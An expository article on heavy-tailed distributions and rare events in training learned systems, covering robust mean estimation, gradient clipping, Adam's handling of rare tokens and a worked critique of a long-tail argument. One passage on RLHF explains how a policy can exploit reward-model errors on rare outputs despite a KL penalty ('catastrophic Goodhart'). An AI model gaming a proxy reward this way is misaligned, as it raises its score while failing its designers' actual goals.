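# Heavy-tailed risks and rare events in the optimisation of learned systems

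## Averages, heavy tails and what training optimises

A probability distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are rare, but not negligibly so. Human height is not heavy-tailed. The average man in the United States is 5 feet 9 inches tall, and few people differ from the average by more than 10 inches. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, contrast height with wealth and health care costs, which differ by orders of magnitude between people. They list earthquakes, power blackouts and computer file sizes among the many quantities that researchers have described as heavy-tailed.

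Heavy-tailed risks and rare events matter for machine learning because engineers usually train and judge a system by its average performance. A few extreme cases can determine an average, and an ordinary sample may contain none of them.

### Training on an average

In supervised learning an engineer has a set of examples, each consisting of an input x and a correct output y, and wants a function h that predicts y from x. A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each prediction, larger for worse errors. The quantity of interest is the expected loss, or risk,

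R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where E stands for the average over every case the system might meet, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can compute R(h), because nobody knows those probabilities. The engineer can compute the average loss on n examples,

Rₙ(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and training is a search for an h that makes this number small. The textbook name is empirical risk minimisation. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), most statistical methods rest on the same substitution of a sample mean for an unknown expected value.

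The law of large numbers justifies this. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the expected loss is finite, Rₙ(h) converges to R(h) as n grows. The variance need not be finite, as *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) notes, though convergence may then be very slow. When the loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error for a finite sample. For a given h, the gap between R(h) and Rₙ(h) is at most √(log(2/η)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − η. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, that is about 1.4 percentage points. The gap can be larger for the function that training selects, because training favours functions that happen to do well on the sample.

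The guarantee depends on the loss being capped at 1. If the loss has no upper bound, how much Rₙ(h) can differ from R(h) depends on how quickly the probability of large losses decreases as the losses get larger.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the function P(X > x), the chance that the quantity X exceeds x, for large x. X is *light-tailed* if its tail shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, that is, if there are constants C and μ > 0 such that P(X > x) ≤ Ce^(−μx) for all x. X is *heavy-tailed* if no such constants exist. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, prove that this is equivalent to E[e^(λX)] being infinite for every λ > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and so is any quantity with an upper limit, however large that limit is.

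Heavy-tailed distributions form a wide class, and most useful results need a little more regularity. Take two independent draws X₁ and X₂ of a non-negative quantity. The distribution is *subexponential* if

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

For large x, the sum of two draws is twice as likely to exceed x as a single draw. Foss and colleagues regard heavy-tailed distributions without this property as mathematical oddities that are unlikely to turn up in practice.

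A *power law* is a distribution whose tail has the form P(X > x) = L(x)x^(−a), where a > 0 is the *tail exponent* and L is a slowly varying function, meaning that L(kx)/L(x) → 1 as x → ∞ for every k > 0. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, P(X > x) = (m/x)^a for all x above a minimum value m. The tail is heavier when a is smaller. Every power law is subexponential, but not every subexponential distribution is a power law. For example, the distribution of a log-normal variable, whose logarithm is normally distributed, is subexponential, but its tail eventually falls faster than any power of x.

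Writers use related terms loosely. "Fat-tailed" sometimes means heavy-tailed and sometimes refers only to power laws. "Long-tailed" technically means that P(X > x + y)/P(X > x) → 1 as x → ∞ for every fixed y > 0, so a quantity that has passed a very high level will almost certainly pass a slightly higher one. In machine learning, however, "the long tail" often means many different kinds of case that are individually rare but collectively common. "Long tail of situations" is a safer name for that idea, because it concerns the variety of cases rather than the size of a quantity.

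### Which averages exist

The tail exponent determines which averages are finite. For a Pareto distribution,

E[X^k] = ∫ x^k · a m^a x^(−a−1) dx, from m to infinity,

and the integral converges only when k < a, in which case it equals a·m^k/(a − k). Setting k = 1 shows that there is no finite mean at a ≤ 1. Setting k = 2 shows that there is no finite variance at a ≤ 2. Heavy tails do not always lead to infinite moments, though. All the moments of a log-normal distribution are finite.

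*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that when a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of any sample is still finite but never converges, because enough repeated measurements will eventually include an enormous value. The typical size of the largest of n draws grows as n^(1/a). At a = 0.8, ten times as many draws make the largest about 18 times larger, so the largest value grows faster than the number of draws by which the total is divided.

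### Why one term can account for a large sum

A very large sum of two draws could consist of one huge value and one ordinary value, or of two fairly large ones. With a Pareto distribution with a = 2 and m = 1, a sum of 100 or more is much more likely to come from one huge value. The chance that at least one draw exceeds 100 is about 2 in 10,000. The chance that both exceed 50 is (1/2,500)², or about 1.6 in 10 million, which is more than a thousand times smaller. With a normal distribution, two moderately large values are the more likely explanation, because a single extreme value is so improbable.

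For subexponential distributions, the pattern extends to any fixed number of terms. The probability that the sum exceeds x, divided by the probability that the largest term alone exceeds x, approaches 1 as x grows. Foss and colleagues call this the principle of a single big jump.

When a sum has many terms, how large it must be before one term dominates depends on the tail exponent a. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, describe two regimes. For a below 2, any excess far beyond the sum's usual fluctuations comes from one term. For a above 2, where the variance σ² is finite, a moderate excess comes from many terms each being slightly high, and one term dominates only when the excess is greater than roughly σ√((a − 2) n log n). For 10,000 terms with a = 3, that threshold is about three standard deviations of the sum.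 A light-tailed model may therefore describe the sum's usual behaviour quite well but be badly wrong about its worst outcomes.

The largest term's share of a total depends on the distribution and the number of terms. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) collects the relevant results. If the mean is finite, the share shrinks to zero as the number of terms grows. If a is below 1, the share stays substantial however many terms there are, and the total is on average 1/(1 − a) times its largest term, which is twice the largest term when a = 0.5.

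### The share of the top 1%

Even when no single term dominates, a small fraction of the terms may. For a Pareto distribution with a > 1, the calculation is short. The value that a fraction q of draws exceeds is h = m·q^(−1/a). The average of the draws above h is a·h/(a − 1), while the average of all draws is a·m/(a − 1). The share of the total held by the top fraction q is therefore

q × h/m = q^(1 − 1/a).

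With q = 0.01, the top 1% hold 10% of the total at a = 2, 22% at a = 1.5 and 66% at a = 1.1. The table lists these shares alongside some of the exponents from *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The table's exponents are 1 lower than the article's because the article defines them from the density.

| Tail exponent a | Mean | Variance | Share of the top 1% | A quantity with a similar exponent |
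|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | infinite | infinite | approaches 100% as the sample grows | battle deaths per head in wars, 1816–1980 |
| 1.1 | finite | infinite | 66% | net worth of the richest Americans |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | 22% | visits to web sites (1.4) |
| 2 | finite | infinite | 10% | citations of scientific papers |
| 2.5 | finite | finite | 6% | sales of bestselling books |

The shares are for an exact Pareto distribution. The real quantities match it only loosely, because they follow a power law only above some minimum, and sometimes over a narrow range. Nair and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers find heavy tails in a new field and declare them universal, and then more careful statistics overturn some of the findings. This happened with claims about the structure of the internet and of power networks.

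The share held by the top 1% is also a poor test for a heavy tail. For an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, the share is 5.6%, only slightly less than for a power law with a = 2.5. It becomes large only as a approaches 1, where samples tend to understate it. Taleb and Douady simulated the case a = 1.1 in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014). The true share is 66%, but the average measured share was 41% in samples of 1,000 draws and 61% in samples of 100 million.

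### Severity, variety and missing data

People often conflate three independent claims about rare events. The first is that severity, the harm per event, is heavy-tailed, as with deaths in wars. Even if there is only one kind of event and observers know all about it, the total harm will still depend heavily on the few largest cases.

Having many kinds of event, each of them rare, is different from having rare events that do great harm. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports that Americans have roughly 1.5 million family names, and that about 75% of the population share the 15,000 most common. A system that handled those 15,000 names perfectly would still meet an unfamiliar one in about a quarter of cases, although a mistake over any one name might do very little harm. People probably confuse the two situations partly because the number of people per name also roughly follows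 a power law, but that power law describes how common each name is rather than how much harm an error does.

Finally, a sample may have missed an event that matters. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, always in the same way and with the same amount of harm, the harm takes only two values, so its tail is light. A test of 1,000 uses will still show no failures about 90% of the time. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* makes a related point about "Black Swans", consequential events outside what an observer can expect or model. Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on what the observer knows, so a turkey's slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. Black Swans can occur without fat tails, though fat tails make them worse.

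These problems need different remedies. More varied training data helps with unfamiliar names but does not limit the largest loss, and limiting losses does not reveal a failure that testers have never seen.

### Training on a reward

Much language model training maximises an average reward instead of minimising an average loss, so the same reasoning about averages applies with the sign reversed. The language model is the *policy*, which gives the probability π(y|x) of each possible output y in response to a prompt x. Training makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

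A policy's *true utility* is how well it does what its designers want. This can rarely be computed, so designers train the policy on a *proxy reward*, a score that estimates true utility with some error.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of this type. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how engineers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences to build a model of them, and then optimise the language model against the preference model's scores. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

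The *reward model* in the middle step takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). In *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response that people preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The formula depends only on differences between scores and does not cap the scores themselves.

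*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy that maximises only the learned score r(x, y) may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual precaution is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π₀, often the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over outputs from the new policy. Training then maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength.

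Because KL divergence is an average, a large relative increase in a rare output's probability adds little to it. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and training raises this to one in a thousand without changing the relative probabilities of the other outputs. The KL divergence is then only about 0.006. If the reward model mistakenly gives that output a score of 10,000, the average reward rises by about 10. The same arithmetic explains *catastrophic Goodhart*, in which optimisation raises the proxy reward without limit while true utility stays at its starting level.

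Some newer methods for training models on mathematical and coding problems use neither a reward model nor a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 when a rule judges the final answer equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. It omits the penalty because a reasoning model may have to move far from its starting point. A reward with only two possible values cannot be heavy-tailed, although the harm from acting on a wrong answer still can be.

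## Learning an average that rare events dominate

When the tail exponent a is between 1 and 2, a sample mean still converges to the true mean, but slowly.

### How much data a heavy-tailed average needs

If the variance σ² is finite, the mean of n independent draws typically misses the true mean by about σ/√n, so ten times the accuracy costs 100 times the data. For a power law with a between 1 and 2, the largest draw, typically of order n^(1/a), sets the size of the error. Dividing it by n gives an error in the mean of roughly

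n^(1/a) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

At a = 1.5, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of n, so ten times the accuracy takes about 1,000 times the data. At a = 1.2, it takes about a million times the data.

The errors are also lopsided when only the high side of the distribution has a heavy tail. Most samples contain too few very large values, so their averages fall below the true mean, while an occasional sample's average is far above it.

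No other estimator has a better rate in general. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) considers distributions with mean μ and finite E|X − μ|^p, where p is between 1 and 2. A power law meets this condition for every p below a. For any estimator, some distribution of this kind produces errors of order n^(−(1 − 1/p)).

The proof uses two distributions that are often impossible to tell apart by looking at a sample. Both give 0 except with a small probability q, when one gives c and the other gives −c. If q = 1/n, a sample of n draws from either distribution is all zeros about 37% of the time. The estimate must then be the same in both cases, although the means are c/n and −c/n.

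### Truncation and median-of-means

Better estimators can still make very large errors less likely. In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) studied repeated choices between options whose average rewards are unknown, and compared error bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ. The bound for the sample mean is proportional to (1/δ)^(1/p), while the bounds for truncation and median-of-means grow only as a power of log(1/δ). At p = 1.5, reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 makes the sample mean's bound about 22 times larger and the other bounds about 1.3 times larger.

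*Truncation* removes or reduces extreme values before averaging. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues analyse, the user must know a number u that is at least as large as E|X|^p. The t-th draw counts as zero if its size exceeds (ut/log(1/δ))^(1/p), so the threshold rises as data accumulate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting average exceeds the true mean by no more than

4u^(1/p) · (log(1/δ)/n)^(1 − 1/p).

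Lugosi and Mendelson describe a version that needs no such number, because it sets the thresholds from the data:

1. Split the sample into two halves of n draws each.
2. In one half, find the value that a fraction 16 log(8/δ)/(3n) of the draws exceed, and the matching value at the low end.
3. Cap the draws in the other half at those two values, and average them.

If the variance is finite, the error is at most 9σ√(log(8/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the caps affect about 0.4% of the draws at each end.

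*Median-of-means* divides the sample into k blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. It requires no thresholds. The number of blocks, k, is 8 log(1/δ) rounded up, which gives 37 for δ = 0.01. An enormous draw can distort the average of its own block but has little effect on the median. Each block's average has at least a 75% chance of lying within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean. The median can be further away only if at least half the block averages are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). The error is therefore at most σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

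This guarantee assumes independent draws and a finite variance. A weaker version holds when only a moment of order p is finite. The user does not need to know the variance but must choose δ in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that, without further assumptions, no single estimator can give guarantees this strong at widely different values of δ.

### The price of discounting extreme values

Consider a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a = 1.5, which has a mean of 3. The chance that a draw exceeds 100 is 100^(−1.5), or 0.1%. Capping values at 100 lowers the mean by

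∫ x^(−1.5) dx, from 100 to infinity, = 0.2,

which is about 7% of the total. Replacing those values with zero, as in the version with a known u, lowers the mean by 10%. The loss is much greater with a heavier tail. At a = 1.1, capping the top 0.1% of draws removes 49% of the mean.

Collecting more data does not reduce this bias if the cap stays fixed. With 10,000 draws and a = 1.5, the random error of the capped average is about 0.05, only a quarter of the bias. Raising the cap to c reduces the bias to 2/√c but increases the random error to about 2c^(1/4)/√n. The two are equal at c = n^(2/3), where each is about 2n^(−1/3), the same cube-root rate as before. The chance that a draw exceeds this cap is 1/n, so a cap chosen this way affects about one draw in the sample.

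Median-of-means can give a rare disaster no weight at all. Suppose a system causes a loss of 1 million once in 100,000 uses and no loss otherwise, so the mean loss is 10. In a test of 10,000 uses with 37 blocks, the estimate is zero unless at least 19 blocks contain a disaster, which practically never happens. The guarantee still holds, because it only bounds the error at about 380. The sample mean is hardly more useful in a single test, since it is zero about 90% of the time and usually 100 otherwise. But it averages 10 over many such tests, whereas the median-of-means estimate would be zero in nearly all of them.

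Both remedies gain stability by giving less weight to extreme values. This helps when those values are recording errors, and Lugosi and Mendelson note that the capped mean is robust even to deliberately corrupted data. But it is harmful when the extreme values are real losses that make up much of the average.

### Gradient clipping

Similar problems arise in each step of training. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) picks a small random set of examples, called a minibatch, and computes the gradient g of their average loss, a vector that points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. SGD then changes the model's parameters from w to w − ηg, where η is the step size. Since g is a sample mean, one extreme example can dominate it.

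*Gradient clipping* replaces g with

g · min(1, τ/‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and τ is a threshold. A gradient longer than τ keeps its direction but is shortened to length τ.

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) show why this can be necessary in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* *Gradient noise* is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the gradient of the expected loss. If its variance is infinite, SGD can fail even on the loss w²/2. Each step changes w to (1 − η)w − ηξ, where η is the step size and ξ is the noise, so the variance of w also becomes infinite for any step size fixed in advance.

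If the noise has a finite moment of order p above 1 and the loss is smooth, clipping brings the typical length of the true gradient down to at most order k^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)) after k steps. No algorithm has a better worst-case rate. The rate is k^(−1/4) at p = 2 and k^(−1/5) at p = 1.5. Reducing the gradient to a tenth of its length therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps at p = 2 and 100,000 times as many at p = 1.5.

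The guarantee assumes a clipping threshold suited to the noise and the number of steps. A higher threshold reduces the bias from clipping but lets more noise through. The guarantee also covers only the gradient of the average loss, and a small gradient does not imply that the loss is low or that the model handles rare cases well.

Clipping can worsen results when the noise is mild. In a synthetic experiment in *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), plain averaged SGD performed best without added noise, while clipping and adaptive methods performed better under heavy-tailed noise. Clipping also depends only on the gradient's length, so it shrinks a minibatch gradient 50 times the threshold to a fiftieth of its length, whether the cause was a mislabelled example or a genuine and important rare case. This also reduces the influence of the ordinary examples in that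 minibatch.

### Measurements of gradient noise

Losses, gradient noise and word frequencies can each be heavy-tailed, but a heavy tail in one does not imply one in the others. For example, heavy-tailed word frequencies need not produce heavy-tailed losses. A language model's loss on a token (a word or part of a word) is the negative log of the probability the model gave it. A model that gave equal probability to 50,257 tokens would therefore have a loss of 10.8 on every token, rare or common.

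Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed even in ordinary image classifiers. They trained networks of many sizes on three sets of small images and modelled the noise with α-stable distributions, which can arise as limits of sums of infinite-variance quantities. On CIFAR10, the estimated tail exponent was between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks and between 1.0 and 1.1 for convolutional networks large enough to perform reasonably well. Larger minibatches barely changed the estimates, although averaging over more examples should bring finite-variance noise closer to a normal distribution.

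The method estimates the exponent by comparing the size of sums of entries with the size of single entries, and it assumes that the entries are independent. If all the entries in each sum were equal, the formula would give an exponent of 1 whatever their distribution. Şimşekli and colleagues joined the entries of whole gradients, and these entries are unlikely to be independent, so their estimates may be too low. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) used four other diagnostics in its own experiments and consistently found light tails.

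Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues measured the length of the whole noise vector instead. At the start of training, the noise was well concentrated for ResNet50, an image classifier, but appeared heavy-tailed for the language model BERT. BERT's estimated variance had not settled even as the sample approached 10 million. BERT's noise remained heavy-tailed when random normal inputs replaced text, while a network without BERT's attention layers had heavy-tailed noise only on text. Both the architecture and the data therefore seem to affect whether the noise is heavy-tailed.

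Evidence from 2026 on language models is mixed. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise in nanoGPT, a small language model, with the noise growing in proportion to the gradient. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimates separate exponents for different parts of a 287-million-parameter model. The exponents are near 2 for the attention matrices but between about 1.18 and 1.27 for one set of feed-forward matrices. These estimates also pool the entries of gradients, so the lowest ones need caution.

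*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines the lengths of gradient errors during fine-tuning of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. At five points in training, histograms of these lengths closely resembled a fitted heavy-tailed distribution. Histograms show common errors better than the most extreme ones, so this is weaker evidence about the tail.

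### Rare words and Adam

Adam, long the standard optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradient size. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed heavy-tailed noise as one reason Adam outperforms SGD on language. In their BERT experiments, however, clipping helped SGD, but it still did far worse than Adam. Later work found that Adam keeps its advantage even when every step uses the full dataset, which removes sampling noise.

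Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, proposed rare words as an explanation for Adam's advantage. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the words outside the top 1,000 then make up about a third of all text, though each appears at most about once in 11,000 words. If a training method makes little progress on rare words, the average loss therefore stays high.

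"Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models" compares SGD and Adam by training the language model GPT2-Small on Wikipedia text. It divides the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the least common tokens, while Adam made progress on all ten.

To test whether class imbalance caused the gap between gradient descent and Adam, researchers added it to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which both methods normally reach almost zero loss. They kept the 10 original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each by copying images and marking them with barcodes. Full-dataset gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the data in rare classes, while Adam improved on both halves. A similar gap appeared with a ResNet18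 image classifier and a linear model.

A simplified model from the same work explains the mechanism. Each class has its own parameter, whose gradient is proportional to the class's frequency π. After t steps of gradient descent, the parameter's remaining distance to its best value is (1 − ηπ)^t times the original distance. The step size η cannot be much larger than 1 divided by the frequency of the most common class, or that class's parameter becomes unstable. With η equal to 1 divided by that frequency, the most common class's parameter reaches its best value in one step, but the parameter for a class 1,000 times rarer needs about 700 steps to get halfway. Adam's division largely cancels the factor π, so rare and common classes progress at similar speeds.

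Kunstner and colleagues did not claim that imbalance was the only cause. Theoretical work in 2025 supported the mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies a simplified model that predicts each word from the previous one. It finds that gradient descent gets worse as the vocabulary grows, most strongly when word frequencies follow Zipf's law. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which the probabilities of different words depend on one another, as they do in real language models.

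Experiments with larger models have shown that rare words are only part of the explanation. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) compares minibatch sizes of 64 and 1,024. The imbalance between words is similar at both sizes, yet SGD performs well at the smaller size and does worse than Adam on both common and rare words at the larger.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested the account more broadly, tuning the step size and momentum for both methods. They trained a model on human DNA with a vocabulary of five tokens, four of them about equally common, and SGD still did about 11% worse than Adam. They also reproduced the gap on a version of the ImageNet photographs with heavy-tailed class frequencies, but a more modern architecture and gradient clipping reduced the gap in training loss from 0.183 to 0.012. Imbalance is therefore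 neither necessary for Adam's advantage nor sufficient to produce a large one.

Some of their results still fit the rare-word account. In a language model, using Adam only for the output layer, which has separate parameters for each token, closed 69% of the gap. In most settings, SGD did better with small minibatches and Adam with large ones. The amount of data was fixed, so small minibatches also meant more steps, which may have given SGD time to learn rare words. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* summarises another explanation, that SGD cannot sustain the large effective step sizes that Adam can.

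Faster progress on rare words does not guarantee accurate probabilities for them. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) identifies a bias in Adam. A rare token is absent on most steps, and on each of these the gradient pushes its probability down slightly. On the few steps when the token appears, the gradient pushes its probability up strongly. SGD adds these pushes, which balance when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency. Adam divides each push by the recent gradient size, which is largest just after the token appears. This weakens the upward push, while the downward pushes become relatively stronger the longer the token stays absent.

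Kar derives the size of the bias for RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, when a token appears at regular intervals. Let κ be the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimiser averages squared gradients. For long intervals, the ratio of the predicted probability to the true frequency approaches

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

This is 77% at κ = 1, 22% at κ = 5 and 3% at κ = 10. Reducing the step size does not change it. When tokens appear at random and κ is large, the bias is greater than the formula predicts.

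Kar also trained a small language model on synthetic data with known probabilities. For tokens expected less than once in 20 minibatches, the model trained using Adam with an averaging time of 20 steps typically predicted a probability only about 7% of the token's frequency. With SGD, the figure was about 80%, and Kar attributes the remaining shortfall to unfinished training. Lengthening Adam's averaging time to 1,000 steps raised its figure to about 94%. Larger minibatches should also reduce the bias. When each minibatch contains millions of tokens, as in the initial training of large models, κ exceeds 1 only for extremely rare tokens. In fine-tuning with small minibatches and a short averaging time, κ can exceed 1 for a substantial part of the vocabulary, though nobody has established how much this affects large models.

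## Many rare situations versus a few enormous losses

Engineers usually deal with rare failures by fixing each one after it appears. In *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth argues that this method fails when rare cases carry most of what matters. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most of a system's value, or most of its risk, lies in rare cases.
2. Each rare problem differs from the others, so fixing one does not fix the rest.
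3. Fixing problems as they appear therefore cannot unlock most of the value or remove most of the risk.

Wentworth's earlier essay *Value of the Long Tail* supports the first premise with two examples. The first is a car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in 100. Wentworth guesses that it would have less than 10% of the value of a fully self-driving car, because someone would still have to sit at the wheel. The second comes from a mortgage startup where Wentworth worked. About 90% of the approval conditions were fairly easy to automate, but most loans still needed a person because they had something odd about them, such as alimony income or an ex-spouse on the title. Each oddity was uncommon, but if a loan can have any of 50 independent oddities, each with a 2% chance, 64% of loans will have at least one.

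### The fire-insurance example

Wentworth's main illustration is a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. It sees around $5 million in claims about once a year, around $25 million about once a decade, and in general about $N million every N^1.5 months. Wentworth gives its expected monthly profit as negative infinity. The company then investigates every big fire and prevents that sort of fire from recurring. This eventually eliminates 95% of fires, but larger fires have different causes, so the expected profit is still negative infinity.

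That answer is wrong on the most natural reading of the figures. Suppose claims exceed N million dollars once every N^1.5 months. Then P(X > N) = N^(−1.5), which is a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 and a minimum of $1 million. It fits the two stated cases, since 5^1.5 is about 11 months and 25^1.5 is 125 months. Claims then average $3 million a month, so the company loses $500,000 a month on average and should raise its premiums, even though in most years its claims would average less than its revenue.

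Prevention also works well on this reading. Claims exceed $25 million in one month out of 125. Those months account for (1/125)^(1 − 1/1.5), or 20%, of the expected cost, by the formula for the share of the top fraction. Preventing all the smaller claims would remove the other 80% and leave an average profit of $1.9 million a month. Preventing only the smallest 95% of monthly claims would still remove 63% of the cost.

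The infinite mean comes from treating the power law as a density, as a mathematical note in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* does. If N^(−1.5) is a density, the tail exponent is only 0.5. Claims would then exceed $25 million every five months, which is compatible with the once-a-decade figure only if "around $25M" means within a band about $2 million wide.

Some commenters objected that an insurer's liability is limited. One supposed that the bill would be $10 billion even if every insured building burned down, and concluded that the company would be profitable. That conclusion is wrong on both readings, as the table shows.

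| | a = 1.5 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How often monthly claims exceed $25 million | every 125 months | every 5 months |
| Average monthly claims without a cap | $3 million | infinite |
| Average monthly claims with a $10 billion cap | $2.98 million | $199 million |
| Share of the capped cost removed by preventing all claims below $25 million | about 80% | 2% |

With a = 1.5, the mean is finite even without the cap, and the cap hardly changes it. With a = 0.5, the cap replaces an infinite cost with one about 80 times the company's revenue, and preventing the smaller claims still achieves almost nothing. Wentworth's lesson therefore depends on the exponent and does not need an infinite mean. Another commenter pointed out that claims could follow a power law in every observed case and still have a hard limit at some larger size. Anyone applying the example to a real system would have to show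 that the power law holds at the sizes that matter.

Wentworth adds that prevention may make matters worse by removing the "warning bells", the fires that are large but not disastrous. A commenter asked why fires with unrelated causes would have given any warning of the disastrous ones. This is a fair objection, because the second premise requires the causes to differ, and the more they differ, the less people can learn about disastrous fires from smaller ones.

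### Many corner cases with limited harm

Wentworth accepts that the insurance example is unrealistic and says in the comments that most long-tail problems come from large numbers of unrelated corner cases, each with significant but bounded consequences, rather than from events of unlimited size. Wentworth makes an exception for existential catastrophe, where commenters disagree about whether the analogy with rare mistakes holds.

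In this second version, a self-driving car has 100 subsystems, and any six can interact to cause a new kind of problem. Wentworth counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems can arise. There are only about 1.2 billion different sets of six, but that is still far more than engineers could examine one by one.

The number of possible failures does not determine how often failures happen. One commenter argued that a car that is safe on 99% of trips tends to fail in simple ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth replied that engineers who still face such failures have not yet started on the long tail of rare situations.

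When the harm per failure is limited, a product's risk can also fall sharply without its value rising much. If all failures do about the same harm, preventing 95% of them prevents about 95% of the harm, however many kinds of failure there are. But a car that fails a twentieth as often may still need a driver, so it may not provide the value of a self-driving one. The first premise can therefore be true of a product's value but false of its risk.

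A commenter in the same thread proposed that value depends on a threshold. Customers may reject a product until its failure rate is very low, because the risks are unacceptable, because small failure rates add up over many users, or because other people cannot build on something unreliable. In the commenter's illustration, a product with a failure rate of 0.1% gets 1% of its potential market. At 0.01% it gets 50%, and at 0.001% it gets 99%. Sales grow enormously over a short range of failure rates, but they don't follow a power law. Depending on the field, testing and fixing can sometimes lower the failure rate to the threshold. Wentworth agreed and said the commenter had explained it better.

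One commenter noted that large technology companies write buggy but extremely valuable programs and fix problems as they come up. Wentworth answered that such programs do not need to be highly reliable, and that the companies would not have survived if one bug in 100 had killed somebody. Fixing problems as they come up works only if the company survives each one. Wentworth's counterexample was Knight Capital, once the largest high-frequency trader in US equities. On August 1, 2012, someone accidentally connected a component that generated random test orders to the real market. Staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, too late to save the firm.

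### How quickly fixing problems helps

A simple model shows when the second version of Wentworth's argument is right. Suppose failures of kind i occur with probability pᵢ per mile, and engineers fix each kind permanently the first time they see it. Kind i remains after n miles only if it has not yet occurred, so the expected remaining failure rate is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.

If a car initially fails once every 1,000 miles and its failures come from 1,000 equally common kinds, each kind occurs once in a million miles. If engineers fix each kind when it first occurs, 37% of the original failure rate remains after a million miles, and less than 0.01% remains after 10 million. If the same failures come from a billion equally common kinds, engineers will have fixed about 10,000 kinds after 10 million miles and lowered the failure rate by only 0.001%.

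Real failures are probably not equally common. If the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to k^(−s), with s above 1, the remaining failure rate falls roughly as n^(−(1 − 1/s)), like the error in a heavy-tailed average with s in place of a. At s = 1.2, reducing failures to a tenth takes about a million times as many miles. Fixing problems keeps helping, but each further improvement takes many more miles than the last.

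The model's assumptions about repairs are optimistic, because real repairs are sometimes incomplete and some introduce new faults. But a single repair may also prevent related failures that nobody has seen.

### Measuring how much of the tail is new

Engineers can estimate the share of unfamiliar failures without knowing how many kinds exist. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

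N₁/n,

where n is the number of recorded failures and N₁ is the number of kinds recorded exactly once. If 300 of 1,000 recorded failures are the only ones of their kind, about 30% of future failures will be of new kinds.

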